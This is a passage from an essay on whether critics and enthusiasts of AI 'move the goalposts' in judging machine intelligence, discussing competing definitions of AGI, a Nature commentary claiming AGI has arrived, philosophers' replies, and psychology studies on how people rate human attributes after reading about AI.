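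Another reply is that benchmarks were only ever proxies for ability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues this in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. She accepts that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but says that tests designed for people assume the test-taker hasn't memorised much of the internet, and that a system can be right for the wrong reasons. One neural network learned to classify skin lesions partly by whether there was a ruler in the photograph, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions.

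This reply is most convincing from critics who gave it before models passed the test. Bender and Koller did so in 2020 by acknowledging that memorised responses might earn high scores. It is less convincing from critics who cited low scores as evidence while models were still failing. Bowman criticised the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper for using scores in this way.

Some critics add that they never defined understanding by a score or a conversation, and the publication dates support this. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that judges in a March 2025 Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. Searle had rejected this kind of evidence in 1980, and Block in 1981, so they can't have changed their criteria in response to that result.

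### Declaring victory

Enthusiasts can move the goalposts closer by choosing an easier definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the many available. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that much of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive comes from differing definitions. One requires the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, while another requires a system that automates nearly all AI research.

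*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and shows that the answer depends on the definition of AGI. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, on a psychological profile, and on Chollet's standard of how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The claim could not be judged under an economic definition without data on how much human work AI had replaced. One person selected and scored all the definitions, so another scorer might disagree on some. Still, enthusiasts and critics can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts by using different definitions.

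In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Nature commentary published in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues declared that AGI had arrived. They proposed three tiers of evidence. The first includes ordinary literacy and conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries. They say language models have reached the first two, and that few people reach the third.

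The philosopher Daniel Story noticed a shift in the commentary's argument, according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous where readers discussed it. The commentary starts by defining artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics object that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, it calls the requirement an anthropocentric bias, although its own starting definition mentions humans. It does give a reason for the change, which is that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Even so, the definition it defends at the end is easier to meet than the one it starts with.

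They also set a lower standard for a world model. In their view, having one "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". The researchers who studied Othello-GPT required an internal record that the model uses. By the looser standard, Block's table of conversations would have a world model, because it contains a sensible reply to every hypothetical question.

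Chen and colleagues also set aside several weaknesses, arguing that people have false memories too, that intelligence doesn't require a system to set its own goals, and that a slow learner may end up as good as a fast one. Each point is fair, but they don't say which weakness would count against AGI. They say any exact threshold would be arbitrary, which may be true, but a rough one stated in advance would still let somebody show that they were wrong.

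There is no sign that they held a stricter definition before writing the commentary, so they pass the first test as individuals. The charge applies better to the argument within the commentary than to the positions they have taken over their careers.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on the blog that output alone could never establish intelligence. When another reader asked whether any performance would persuade him, he answered, "No, of course not." He compared the problem to judging fruit in a shop by its appearance after learning that people have been making imitations. He argued that knowing how something came about should affect what we infer from its looks, and he would want evidence that a machine works in ways appropriately similar to our minds. He added that nobody yet knows how our minds work, so his standard can't currently be applied to any machine.

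Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that engineers build language models to produce the signs that such tests look for. He calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it. This is a good objection to a Turing test, since developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. It is much weaker against a proof of an open conjecture, because fluent prose doesn't affect whether a proof checker accepts the proof.

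He prefers to say that a model behaves "as if" it knew the law. He concedes that this distinction hardly matters for code, which either runs or doesn't, and says a machine can be useful without being intelligent. He defines intelligence as an inner state, which no test can detect. But he also writes that current systems fail to act as if they knew the law in ways that matter to legal practice, such as valuing truth. Lawyers could test that claim by comparing how often models and junior colleagues cite cases that don't exist.

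### How often anyone has measured it

People make this charge far more often than they test it. The psychologists Santoro and Monin came closest to testing it in five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), the research began after the program AlphaGo beat the world's top players at the board game Go, when Santoro and Monin noticed that people turned the conversation to what AI still couldn't do.

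Researchers listed 20 human attributes, ten that people share with AI, such as using logic or language, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as humour and morality. About 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher than those who read about trees did. The researchers had predicted that they would also rate logic and language lower, but they did not.

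So the study supports only half of the charge. Participants gave more importance to the attributes that machines lack, but no less to those that machines have. They may not have downgraded logic, for example, because they thought people were still better at it than machines. In an earlier survey, 200 people had rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, even on doing computations.

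The experiment also measured views on what is essential to being human, which is a different question from what counts as intelligence. It compared two groups from the general public on one occasion, so it can't show whether a particular critic changed a criterion after a machine met it.

Stories about moving goalposts leave out people who concede, but a direct count would have to include them. One researcher told Nautilus that, to his surprise, results had moved him towards the view that pattern matching and more data are enough for general intelligence. Chollet called o3's score a genuine breakthrough.

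To test the charge, researchers could ask 100 critics and 100 enthusiasts to write down a result that would change their minds if it occurred within two years, and whether that result alone would be enough. After two years, judges who had not chosen the participants would record whose results had occurred, and which of those people conceded, gave an independent reason for revising their criterion, or simply named a different result. If 40 people in each group had seen their result occur, the margin of error on the difference between the groups could be as large as 22 percentage points, so the study would detect only a large difference in how often critics and enthusiasts move their goalposts.
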